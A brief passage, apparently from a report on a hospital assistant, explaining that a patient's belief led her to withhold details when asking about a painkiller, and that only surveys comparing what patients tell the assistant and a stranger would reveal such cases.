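Logs would not reveal the belief of the patient at St Brendan's, because it affected only what she left out. To find people like her, the hospital or a regulator would have to ask patients what they would tell the assistant when asking about a painkiller, and compare that with what they would tell a stranger.
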